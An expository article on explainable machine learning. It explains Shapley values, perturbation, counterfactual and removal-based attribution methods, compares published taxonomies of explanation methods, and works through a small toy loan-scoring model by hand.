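# How Machine Learning Explanation Methods Are Classified and How They Relate

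## What goes into an explanation method, and what comes out?

Explanation methods are procedures that help people understand what a machine learning model does. Such a model turns inputs into an output using a rule that a training algorithm has fitted to data. For example, a bank's model may turn income, savings and debts into a credit score, and a hospital's may turn the pixels of a scan into a probability of disease. People can read some of these rules directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few coefficients, but they cannot read a neural network with millions of parameters in the same way. Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from this difference in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat a simple model as its own best explanation and argue that a complex model needs a simpler one that approximates it. The field that studies these approximations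 and other ways of making models intelligible is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning.

Some researchers train only models that people can read. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook, Christoph Molnar calls this interpretability by design and contrasts it with post hoc methods, which analysts apply to a trained model without changing it. Model-specific post hoc methods use the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. Model-agnostic ones only need to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, so they work on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a vendor's model whose internals are hidden.

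In most of this literature, the trained model is a function f. Its input x is a list of features x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which is one input variable, such as income or a single pixel. The output f(x) is a number, which in classification is usually the score or probability of one class. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a particular applicant got a particular score. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, such as how much income matters to the scores of all applicants. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports that researchers usually present both kinds of explanation in the same format, as a score for each feature's influence.

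Many methods also need a baseline, the reference against which they compare the prediction. If low income lowered an applicant's score by three points, that is three points relative to some baseline, perhaps the average applicant or an applicant with typical values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices: an input of all zeros, the population mean, inputs drawn from the training data, or a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. This choice can change the explanation completely, but users often leave it to the software's default.

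### Attribution, perturbation, counterfactual

Feature attribution distributes a model's score for a specific input, such as a loan application, over the input's features (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). The result is a list of positive and negative numbers. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the Titanic's passenger list. The model starts from a prior survival probability of 32% and predicts 67% for one passenger. Being female adds more than the full 35-point increase, while travelling third class lowers the prediction and being an adult lowers it slightly.

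Perturbation-based methods systematically change input features and combine the resulting changes in the output into a measure of importance, according to *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). In image analysis, the change is often a grey patch placed over part of the image. A pathologist's software, for example, can cover one region of a tissue slide after another and record where the predicted diagnosis shifts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) classifies this technique, called occlusion, as a perturbation method, along with random masking and fitting small surrogate models to the altered inputs.

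A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year and explains that it would have offered one at £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible and holds every other variable constant. It doesn't give scores for features, and several different counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal.

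The labels "attribution", "perturbation" and "counterfactual" overlap because they describe different aspects of a method. "Attribution" refers to the output, a list of numbers. "Perturbation" refers to the technique, and "counterfactual" refers to the question of what would have had to be different. All three can apply to one method. For example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method alters inputs and returns a list of contributions, and Covert and colleagues argue that removing a feature to see what happens is a simple form of counterfactual reasoning.

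Published classifications therefore differ in how they relate perturbation, feature-based and counterfactual methods. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) places perturbation inside the feature-based family, whereas the pathology taxonomy treats the two as separate families. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies perturbation as a branch of counterfactual explanation, while *Learning Marked Temporal Point Process Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) classifies counterfactual explanation as a perturbation-based technique within feature attribution. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) separates counterfactuals from attribution on the grounds that they address different questions. Readers therefore can't fully infer a method's calculation from one of these terms in a paper's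 title.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

A toy model makes the differences visible. A bank scores applicants by the formula

f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂

where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings. Each is either low (−1) or high (+1). In the bank's population the two are independent and both values are equally common, so the four possible applicants are equally frequent. The bank also records a third feature, shoe size, x₃, which does not appear in the formula. It grants a loan when the score is zero or more.

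| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| high (+1) | high (+1) | 7 | loan |
| high (+1) | low (−1) | −1 | refusal |
| low (−1) | high (+1) | −3 | refusal |
| low (−1) | low (−1) | −3 | refusal |

The baseline is the mean of the four scores, which is 0. The applicant who wants an explanation has low income, low savings and a score of −3. An attribution for her has to account for the three-point gap between her score and the baseline.

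If the formula were only 3x₁ + 2x₂, we would not need an explanation method. Low income would lower the score by three points and low savings by two, and these contributions would add up to the score. But the last term, 2x₁x₂, depends on both features. For this applicant, x₁ and x₂ are both −1, so the term adds two points. Low income and low savings together therefore lower her score by less than the sum of their separate effects, and someone has to decide which feature gets credit for the difference.

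### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for making that decision comes from game theory. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Lloyd Shapley asked what a player in a cooperative game can expect from taking part, given what every possible group of players could earn by itself. Machine learning researchers adopted his answer by treating features as players and the model's output as the earnings.

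The translation needs a value function v, which gives the model's output when only a chosen set S of features is treated as known. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to fill the gap. Štrumbelj and Kononenko let the missing features run through all their possible values, with equal weight, and average the predictions. For the loan applicant this gives four numbers:

| What is known about her | Average score |
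|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| low income | −3 |
| low savings | −2 |
| low income and low savings | −3 |

The second row is the mean of −3 and −3, her scores with low income and either high or low savings. The third is the mean of −1 and −3. Knowing her shoe size changes none of these values. Because income and savings are independent here, the averages would be the same if the analyst drew the missing value only from people who resemble her in the known one. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) note in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* that the two ways of filling in missing values give the same result for independent features, but real incomes and savings are seldom independent.

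With n features in the full set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of the feature, the change in the average score when i becomes known in addition to S. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple reading. If the features arrive one by one in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is thus a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

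For the applicant, shoe size contributes nothing wherever it comes in the order, so only the order of income and savings matters.

- If income comes first, the average score moves from 0 to −3, and income receives −3. Savings then moves it from −3 to −3 and receives 0.
- If savings comes first, the average score moves from 0 to −2, and savings receives −2. Income then moves it from −2 to −3 and receives −1.

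Both orders are equally likely, so income gets the average of −3 and −1, which is −2, and savings gets the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. Shoe size gets 0. The total is −3, the gap between her score and the mean. The formula gives the same result with all three features. The weights for income are then 1/3 when nothing is known, 1/6 when only savings is known, 1/6 when only shoe size is known and 1/3 when both are known, and the weighted sum of −3, −1, −3 and −1 is again −2.

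Each added feature doubles the number of sets, so working through every set is easy with three features but soon becomes impractical. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, which form more than a million sets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead sampled random orders of the features and averaged over the sample.

What recommends this rule over others is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms, which the explanation literature usually states as four:

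- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline, here −3.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive equal contributions.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output, such as shoe size, receives zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each feature's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two parts.

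Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as part of the task, because the aim was to divide up the entire difference. They defend a slightly stronger form of additivity, arguing that an attribution forces a linear description onto the model and should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

All four axioms are needed to single out the Shapley value. Borgonovo and colleagues list efficiency, symmetry and additivity as the axioms and mention the null player property as a further result, but the first three are not enough. A rule that splits −3 equally, assigning −1 each to income, savings and shoe size, also satisfies them. Shapley needed only three axioms because his version of efficiency already excluded payments to players who contribute nothing.

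Sarpong and Commey also sketch why only one rule can satisfy all the axioms. In a game that pays 1 when every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise, players outside the team never make a difference, so the null player axiom gives them nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity fixes the contributions for every value function. However, the proof takes the value function as given, so it does not specify how to fill in missing features. It also does not show that the axioms should be accepted.

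### Three answers to one refusal

Other well-regarded methods give different numbers from these. For the same applicant, model and baseline, one common measure of influence gives −3 for income and −2 for savings, and another gives −1 and 0. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) sorts such measures by how much of the features' joint effect they include. Depending on the method, then, the applicant's low savings lowered her score by two points, one point or nothing. The last answer is strange, because the bank refuses everyone whose savings are low.

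She can't learn from any of the three lists how to get the loan either. High income alone would bring her score to −1 and high savings alone would leave it at −3, so she would still be refused in both cases. Changing both would bring it to 7 and get her the loan. Someone who tested one feature at a time and looked only at the decision would conclude that neither income nor savings affects it.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe this problem with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Its value is 1 and stays 1 if either term is hidden, so hiding one term at a time makes both look irrelevant. The bank's refusals have the same form, because it refuses anyone with low income or low savings. Their calculation therefore carries over if the output to be explained is the refusal itself, counted as 1, instead of the score. Three applicants in four are refused, so the average output is three quarters. The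 Shapley value splits the remaining quarter equally, giving income and savings an eighth each. The two therefore matter equally to the decision, although income mattered twice as much as savings to the score. An applicant who responded to the first explanation by finding a better-paid job would still be refused, because their savings would still be low.

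## How are explanation methods classified?

Most surveys of explanation methods offer a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts methods into classes by chosen criteria, or axes. The usual axes include scope (local or global), model dependence (model-agnostic or model-specific) and timing (interpretable by design or post hoc). A fourth is the type of result, such as a list of scores, a set of rules or a changed input. A fifth is the technique that produces the result, such as perturbing inputs or computing gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each input). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) still lists four of these: scope, model dependence, explanation type and timing.

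Scope, model dependence and timing won't help the employee much, because Shapley values, occlusion and counterfactual search can all be local, model-agnostic and post hoc. They differ in result and technique, and the surveys disagree on these two axes.

Four tests are useful for judging a taxonomy. First, each level should apply a single criterion. Sorting animals into birds, mammals and nocturnal species, for example, mixes two. Second, classes on the same level should not overlap unless the overlap is stated. Third, the classes together should cover the methods in use. Fourth, the taxonomy should help someone choose a method.

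### The large surveys

The survey by Guidotti and colleagues (2018) starts from the problem an explanation has to solve. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), the survey distinguishes four problems: explaining a whole model, explaining a single outcome, inspecting a model's behaviour, and designing a transparent model from the start. It describes each method by the problem it solves, the kind of explanation it gives, the type of data and the type of black-box model. These four properties are separate, so the scheme does well on the first test. But the three conflicting answers about the applicant's refusal all explain a single outcome, so the type of problem does not distinguish them.

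Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, built a tree instead. As Speith (2022) describes it in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, the tree first separates models that people can read from post hoc methods, and then model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones. The lowest level consists of explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Model-specific methods have some further classes, such as changes to a network's architecture. This level fails the first two tests. "Visual" describes a format, "local" a scope and "feature relevance" a result, so a heat map showing which pixels mattered for one diagnosis fits all three.

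*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviews more than 50 surveys and merges their terms into one scheme, which it illustrates with more than 50 methods. According to Paterakis and colleagues, the scheme's three main parts are the problem definition, the explanator (the component that produces the explanation) and the metrics for evaluating the result. Its strength is its broad coverage, and it also includes how well an explanation performs, which the older axes omit.

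*Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises a survey that divides explanation methods into four classes. One class, sensitivity analysis, contains methods that change inputs to test how sensitive the predictions are. Another contains methods for interpreting trained black-box models. Occlusion interprets a trained model by changing its inputs, so it fits both classes, and the boundary between them is hard to defend.

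### Eleven taxonomies compared

Speith's review covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, chosen as representative and without a systematic search. It sorts the taxonomies themselves by the approach their authors took:

- The functioning-based approach classifies methods by how they extract information from a model, for example by perturbing inputs or by using the model's internal structure.
- The result-based approach classifies them by what they deliver: feature importance, a surrogate model (a simpler model that imitates the original) or examples.
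- The conceptual approach describes each method on several independent axes, such as scope and stage. One such scheme, by Sokol and Flach, has more than 30.
- The mixed approach combines these criteria in one tree, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did.

Some terms for explanation methods are misleading. For example, some authors use "explanation by simplification" to mean a surrogate model, although a reader might expect a simplification of the original model. Authors also disagree about which classes matter, and they put the same method in different classes even when their classes are comparable. Speith's clearest example is Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two methods that explain a neural network's output by comparing the input with a reference. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller list Integrated Gradients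 under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that use the network's structure. Both classifications are reasonable, because both methods compare an input with an altered one and use the network's internals. Each label therefore fits both methods, and the authors had to pick one.

Speith recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it brings the main distinctions together, but later warns that its lowest level is highly misleading, since a method such as LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) could belong to all four classes there. The warning is in tension with the recommendation, because newcomers are the readers least likely to notice this problem.

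Speith's own proposal classifies each method separately by stage, scope, applicability, functioning, result and output format, and a method may have several entries under one heading. This satisfies the first test and replaces exclusive classes with openly overlapping ones. Speith also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree that guides users to a method through questions. The proposal is weakest under the heading "result", where Speith places counterfactuals under feature relevance. The counterfactual for the loan applicant is a person with high income and high savings. It contains no measure of how relevant either feature is, and it could just as well count as an example. Speith concedes that the class may need subdivisions.

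### Sorting by mathematical choices

A newer kind of taxonomy classifies methods by how they calculate explanations. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) cover only local attribution methods, most of which are designed to produce contributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. They argue that every such method depends on one or more of five choices, and that many disagreements between methods come from these choices.

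| Choice | Question it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be missing? | TreeSHAP |
| Reference | With what do we compare the prediction? | Integrated Gradients |
| Path | By what route does the input change from the reference to its actual values? | Blur Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
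| Conservation rule | What total stays constant as the method works back through a network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, with a choice of two value functions. One fills in missing features from a reference dataset, ignoring the known features. The other weights branches by the share of training data that went down each one. When features are correlated, the two can give different values for the same prediction, so a description of a TreeSHAP analysis is incomplete unless it says which was used.

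Integrated Gradients starts at the reference and moves every feature towards its actual value at the same pace. Along the way, it multiplies each feature's gradient by the change in that feature and adds up the products. We can try it on the loan formula, which accepts values between low and high even though no applicant has them. If the reference is the midpoint, where income, savings and the score are all 0, the applicant's low income receives −2 and her low savings −1, the same as their Shapley values. If the reference is the successful applicant, whose score is 7, they receive −6 and −4, which are equally correct for that reference and add up to the ten-point gap between the two applicants.

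The path also matters. Suppose we return to the midpoint but move income all the way before changing savings. The score falls from 0 to −3 in the first step and stays there in the second, so income receives −3 and savings 0. Blur Integrated Gradients changes the path for images, starting from a heavily blurred copy and sharpening it step by step, whereas the standard method often starts from a black image and brightens it.

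LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The analyst's choice of copies and weights determines what "local" means. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a version of LIME that uses a particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity, which makes the coefficients Shapley values. For the loan applicant, these coefficients are −2 and −1.

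Layer-wise relevance propagation works only on neural networks. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, splitting it among the neurons so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. It cannot explain the loan formula unless someone first rewrites the formula as a network, and different networks for the same formula may lead to different explanations.

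These five choices describe methods but do not divide them into exclusive classes. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs both a reference and a path. Sarpong and Commey sort methods into four families: Shapley, path-based, gradient and backpropagation, and perturbation. These families overlap too, since their survey puts KernelSHAP in the Shapley family and LIME in the perturbation family but describes KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME.

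### Axioms and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey also compare 27 methods on nine axioms in a single matrix. Each cell shows whether a method satisfies an axiom always, only under certain conditions, or not in general. Exact Shapley values satisfy completeness, their name for efficiency in this setting, but occlusion doesn't. If we replace only the applicant's income with its average, occlusion credits income with −1. Doing the same with her savings gives a credit of 0. The credits add up to −1, although her score is three points below the mean. LIME satisfies completeness only with KernelSHAP's weights.

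The matrix is more useful for this kind of comparison than a family name, but some of its ticks need qualifying. FullGrad, a gradient method that also counts a network's constant terms, gets a tick for completeness because its contributions add up to the prediction itself. The survey acknowledges that this total differs from the prediction minus the baseline, so a tick in the completeness column can refer to either total.

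A more doubtful tick in the matrix marks exact Shapley values as always giving zero to a feature the model does not use. This is true for marginal removal, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, but it can fail for conditional removal, which the survey also allows. If shoe size were correlated with income in the bank's population, learning an applicant's shoe size would change her expected score, so shoe size would receive credit even though the formula never uses it. The null player axiom would still hold, because shoe size would no longer be a null player in the value function.

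To make such choices visible, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist in three parts:

- The question: the model and the exact output to be explained, the definition of a feature, and the reference.
- The method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error.
- The evidence: a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model's weights; measures of faithfulness and stability; and the known failure modes that apply.

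The checklist's sample report for a credit-risk model is one paragraph long. It lists the probability of default as the output, 14 columns as the features and 1,000 records as the reference sample, with a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. Specifying the output would have settled one puzzle in the loan example, where income matters twice as much as savings to the score but equally to the refusal. The checklist is a proposal that the field has not adopted as a standard.

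Sarpong and Commey exclude counterfactual explanations from this scheme because these explanations address a different question and don't divide a prediction among features. Excluding them keeps the mathematics consistent, but the scheme then covers fewer kinds of explanation and omits the one that the applicant would probably find most useful.

### Users, workflows and an official classification

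Other recent schemes start with the people who need explanations. Paterakis and colleagues divide the work of building and using a model into six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel that communicates the explanation. They match these components to domain experts, data analysts and data scientists, and add a bank of 112 questions that these users may ask. For example, a loan officer may want to know whether the training data were reliable before asking why income lowered one applicant's score. They find that existing explanation research deals mostly with model output. Their scheme exposes this gap, but it puts almost every method discussed so far into one component.

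*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* stays closer to the methods. It tags each one by intent (post hoc or built in), object (local, global or something in between), presentation and methodology, and states that most tags can overlap. For methodology, it uses the ladder of causation, a ranking of causal questions, to divide methods into association, intervention and counterfactual. Tags don't force each method into a single branch as a tree does, so the scheme does well on the second test.

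In September 2025, the international standards organisations ISO/IEC (2025) published an official classification in TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of AI systems. Its "property taxonomy" covers the audience's needs, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the constraints on the method. A separate list of methods distinguishes empirical analysis, post hoc methods, inherently interpretable components, and approaches that depend on a system's architecture or task. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists an identical national adoption.

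The ISO/IEC taxonomy gives companies a shared vocabulary for dealing with regulators, which is one of its stated aims, but it does not settle how methods are classified. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO/IEC describe it as non-exhaustive. Its terms are also broad. A draft from March 2025 defines a feature-based explanation as an explanation of a model's behaviour based on input features. Both a list of feature scores and a counterfactual about income and savings fit that definition.

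### Two methods in eight schemes

How KernelSHAP and a simple counterfactual search are classified depends heavily on the scheme. The search tries changed versions of the applicant and returns the closest one that gets the loan. In this small model, both methods can run on the same four scores. KernelSHAP averages the scores in different combinations and fits a linear model to the averages, while the search picks the one version of the applicant that the bank accepts.

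| Scheme | KernelSHAP | Counterfactual search |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, model dependence and timing | local, model-agnostic, post hoc | local, model-agnostic, post hoc |
| Belle and Papantonis (2021) | feature relevance | local explanation |
| McDermid and colleagues (2021) | feature importance, perturbation-based | example-based explanation |
| Speith, by result | feature relevance and surrogate model | feature relevance |
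| Sarpong and Commey | Shapley family | outside the scheme |
| *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, by methodology | counterfactual | counterfactual |
| Paterakis and colleagues | model output | model output |
| ISO/IEC | post hoc, local | post hoc, local |

The entries for Belle and Papantonis and for McDermid and colleagues come from Speith's comparison, which lists the SHAP methods as a group. Some of the other entries are inferred from a scheme's definitions, and the original paper may not classify those methods itself. For example, KernelSHAP is in the counterfactual class of the visual recognition survey because that survey treats perturbation as a branch of counterfactual explanation.

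Four of the eight schemes don't separate KernelSHAP from the counterfactual search, although KernelSHAP produces a list of numbers and the search produces an altered version of the applicant. Belle and Papantonis do separate them, but their classes overlap, since KernelSHAP is local too. The classification of the counterfactual search is less settled than that of KernelSHAP. Of the five taxonomies in Speith's comparison of individual methods, three don't classify counterfactual explanations, and the other two classify them differently.

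The most practical way to start choosing a method is by the type of result needed. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs a changed input, and a developer who wants to know what lowered a score needs an attribution. The developer then needs the five mathematical choices to specify the attribution, because "feature relevance" covers −2 and −1 as well as −6 and −4. Under the checklist, the bank would have to state whether it had compared the applicant with the midpoint or with the successful applicant, but the checklist would not determine which comparison the bank should give her.

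## What do perturbation-based methods have in common?

Many explanation methods take a feature away from a model, or simulate doing so, and record how the model responds. Covert and colleagues found this step in 26 published methods, which they call removal-based explanations. The 26 include occlusion for images, importance scores for whole datasets, and LIME. Three choices specify each method:

1. Removal: how the method makes a feature unavailable to the model, for example by setting it to zero or by averaging over other people's values.
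2. Behaviour: which quantity the method watches, such as the prediction for one person or the model's error over a dataset.
3. Summary: how the method condenses the results for many sets of features, usually into one score per feature or a short list of important features.

The first two choices define a value function v(S), and the third turns it into an explanation. Any way of removing features can be combined with any model behaviour and any way of summarising the results. Methods that only compute gradients fall outside the framework because they measure the effect of small changes to a feature without removing it.

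### Four methods on the loan model

Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero (the average value in the loan model) and records the change in the prediction. It assigns −1 to the applicant's income and 0 to her savings.

Permutation importance explains a whole population. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column so that people receive each other's values, and measures the error again. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature j as

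VIⱼ = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where yᵢ is the true outcome for person i and L measures the error. Suppose the loan scores match the true outcomes exactly, L is the squared error, and we divide the sum by the number of people. Shuffling gives about half the applicants the opposite income. That moves the score by 10 points for people with high savings and by 2 points for people with low savings, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to half the average of 100 and 4, which is 26. The same calculation gives 16 for savings.

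Lundberg and Lee call the Shapley values of a single prediction SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). For the applicant, these values are −2 and −1. SAGE, a later method by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, applies the Shapley value to the model's error over the dataset. Without any information about an applicant, the best guess is the mean score of 0, with a mean squared error of 17. Knowing income reduces the error to 8, knowing savings reduces it to 13, and knowing both reduces it to 0. Income therefore reduces the error by 9 if it is added first and by 13 if it is added second, an average of 11. Savings reduce it by 4 or 8, an average of 6.

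| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary | Income, savings, shoe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | one prediction | remove one feature | −1, 0, 0 |
| Permutation importance | marginal | error over the dataset | remove one feature | 26, 16, 0 |
| SHAP | conditional by definition, usually marginal in software | one prediction | Shapley value | −2, −1, 0 |
| SAGE | conditional | error over the dataset | Shapley value | 11, 6, 0 |

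Some methods fit their row only loosely. Breiman's procedure measures the error of each altered prediction. The framework's formula averages the altered predictions before measuring the error, so it gives 13 and 8 instead of 26 and 16. Blurring part of an image is a more serious exception. A removed feature should no longer influence the output, but a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain, so Covert and colleagues concede that methods based on blurring don't fully remove features.

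How a method summarizes the model's outputs can matter as much as how it removes features. RISE, an image method, scores a feature by the average output over random sets that include it. For the applicant, this gives −3 for income, −2.5 for savings and −2 for shoe size, which the formula does not use. Shoe size gets a nonzero score because RISE does not subtract the average output over the sets that exclude it.

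### Removal as a counterfactual

Psychologists use the term subtractive counterfactual for mentally deleting an event to judge its influence, such as asking whether a car would have crashed without the rain. John Stuart Mill called the same reasoning the method of difference. Covert and colleagues see removal as this kind of counterfactual, and think this explains why so many researchers arrived at it independently.

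The analogy is imperfect because an applicant always has some income. A removal method therefore has to fill in for the missing value, usually by averaging. Removing the applicant's low income leaves a score of −2, the mean of her actual score, −3, and the −1 she would get with a high income. Occlusion therefore gives her income a credit of −1, which is half the effect of having a low income instead of a high one. A counterfactual method of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed would instead search for a specific change that would get her the loan.

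Covert and colleagues also use psychology to choose the average. According to norm theory, people judge what is normal by summarising remembered and imagined alternatives. According to the "downhill rule", they prefer to imagine changes that make a story more plausible, which suggests giving plausible alternatives more weight. These theories describe how people reason about accidents and other events, so they are weaker evidence about what a bank owes a refused applicant.

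### Four ways to remove a feature

Let S be the known features, M the missing ones and x the person's actual values. The main kinds of removal are:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_M), where r is a reference input such as all zeros.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_M) ], where the missing values come from people in the population, whether or not they resemble x in the known features.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_M) | X_S = x_S ], where they come only from people who share the known values.
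- Retraining: v(S) = f_S(x_S), where f_S is a new model trained on the features in S alone.

Using a fixed baseline takes little computation, but a feature that already equals the baseline can never get credit. When Covert and colleagues explained a handwritten four, the empty gap at the top distinguished it from a nine. The black pixels in that gap got no credit because their value equaled the baseline of zero.

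Marginal removal has two versions, which software users can easily confuse. One copies all the missing values from a single random person, which preserves the relations among them. The other draws each missing value separately. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that multiplies two features. Both features are 0 for half the population and 1 for the rest. The average output is 1/2 in the first version and 1/4 in the second, so the total to be explained also differs.

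Retraining never asks a model about a strange input, but it changes the object of the explanation. The new model may use the remaining features in ways the original did not. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the quantity that retraining without feature j estimates:

ψⱼ = R*(all features except j) − R*(all features)

where R* is the lowest average error that any model could achieve with those features. This measures how much unique information a feature carries, whether or not the bank's model uses it. Covert and colleagues prove that retraining and conditional removal coincide if every model is optimal, which real models seldom are.

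### What happened when the choices were recombined

The framework allows many combinations that nobody had tried. Covert and colleagues tested 80 methods, 68 of them new, on three tasks. For conditional removal, they trained a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the first model's outputs when some features are hidden.

The first task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Across 256 people, the two versions of marginal removal gave almost identical explanations, and conditional removal and retraining gave fairly similar ones. Fixed baselines and uniform random values gave very different results. Among the summaries, RISE's average differed most from the others. Marginal and conditional removal may have given similar results because the features were only weakly related or because the model ignored their relations.

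On images of handwritten digits, the scores depended heavily on how both the explanation and the test removed pixels. The test deleted pixels in order of their supposed importance and measured the rise in the model's error, with a larger rise counting as a better score. When the test replaced deleted pixels with zeros, Shapley values with a zero baseline scored 10.3 and those with the surrogate scored 4.4. When the test used the surrogate to delete pixels, they scored 0.5 and 3.2 respectively. Each explanation scored higher than the other when the test removed pixels the same way it did, so neither result shows which one is better.

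The third task was to find genes that distinguish subtypes of breast cancer, using data on 100 genes from 510 patients. The researchers trained new models on each method's top 1 to 20 genes. Models trained on the genes selected by the surrogate with Shapley values, which is roughly SAGE, performed best overall. This result is good evidence that the method finds informative genes, but it doesn't show how the original model made its predictions.

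### A copied feature

The loan model illustrates this difference precisely. Suppose shoe size now matches income perfectly in the bank's population, so everyone with low income has small shoes and everyone with high income has large ones. The model's formula still doesn't use shoe size.

| What is known about the applicant | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| small shoes | 0 | −3 |
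| low savings | −2 | −2 |
| low savings and small shoes | −2 | −3 |
| low income, with or without the others | −3 | −3 |

Under marginal removal, the Shapley values are still −2 for income, −1 for savings and 0 for shoe size. Under conditional removal, her small shoe size implies that her income is low. Of the six possible orders, income gets −3 in the two where it comes first, −1 in the one where it comes between savings and shoe size, and 0 in the three where it comes after shoe size, because her low income is then already known. The average is −7/6. Shoe size also gets −7/6, for the same reason, and savings get −2/3.

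The three values add up to −3 in both cases. But conditional removal gives shoe size as much credit as income, and shifts a third of the credit for savings to shoe size, which the model never uses. If the bank had left shoe size off the list of features to explain, the conditional values would have been −2 and −1, as before.

Occlusion with conditional removal is even less helpful, giving all three features a score of 0. Removing any single feature leaves the expected score unchanged, because income can be inferred from shoe size and low income fixes the score at −3 whatever the savings. Covert and colleagues saw a similar effect with the digits, where removing one pixel under the surrogate barely affected the model and the explanations were mostly noise.

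### Realistic inputs or the model's own behaviour?

Researchers disagree about which of these answers is right. Papers on the dispute often call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal. They reason that a classifier's output estimates the probability of an outcome given all the features, so its output with some features missing should estimate the probability given the rest. They prove that only conditional removal makes these estimates consistent with one another and with the population. In the loan example, someone who knows only that the applicant has small shoes should expect a score of −3, but marginal removal gives 0. The proof is sound, but it assumes that v(S) is a prediction by someone who knows only S. People who want to know which inputs the formula uses can reject that assumption.

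Hooker and Mentch make the more practical objection that shuffling a column creates combinations that don't exist, such as pregnant men in a medical dataset. The model then has to extrapolate beyond its training data. They simulated outcomes from a linear formula with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance ranked these two above three others with the same coefficients when the model was a random forest or a neural network. The rankings were correct when the model was linear or the features were independent.

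They trace the error in a simpler case, where the outcome depends only on x₁ but x₂ is strongly correlated with it. The training data lie along a diagonal, while the shuffled points fill the whole square. In the empty corners, the forest's trees base their predictions on distant training points, and in some trees x₂ determines which points are used. The forest's predictions there change with x₂, which makes an irrelevant feature look important. The loan formula doesn't show this problem because it is correct for every combination, including low income with large shoes.

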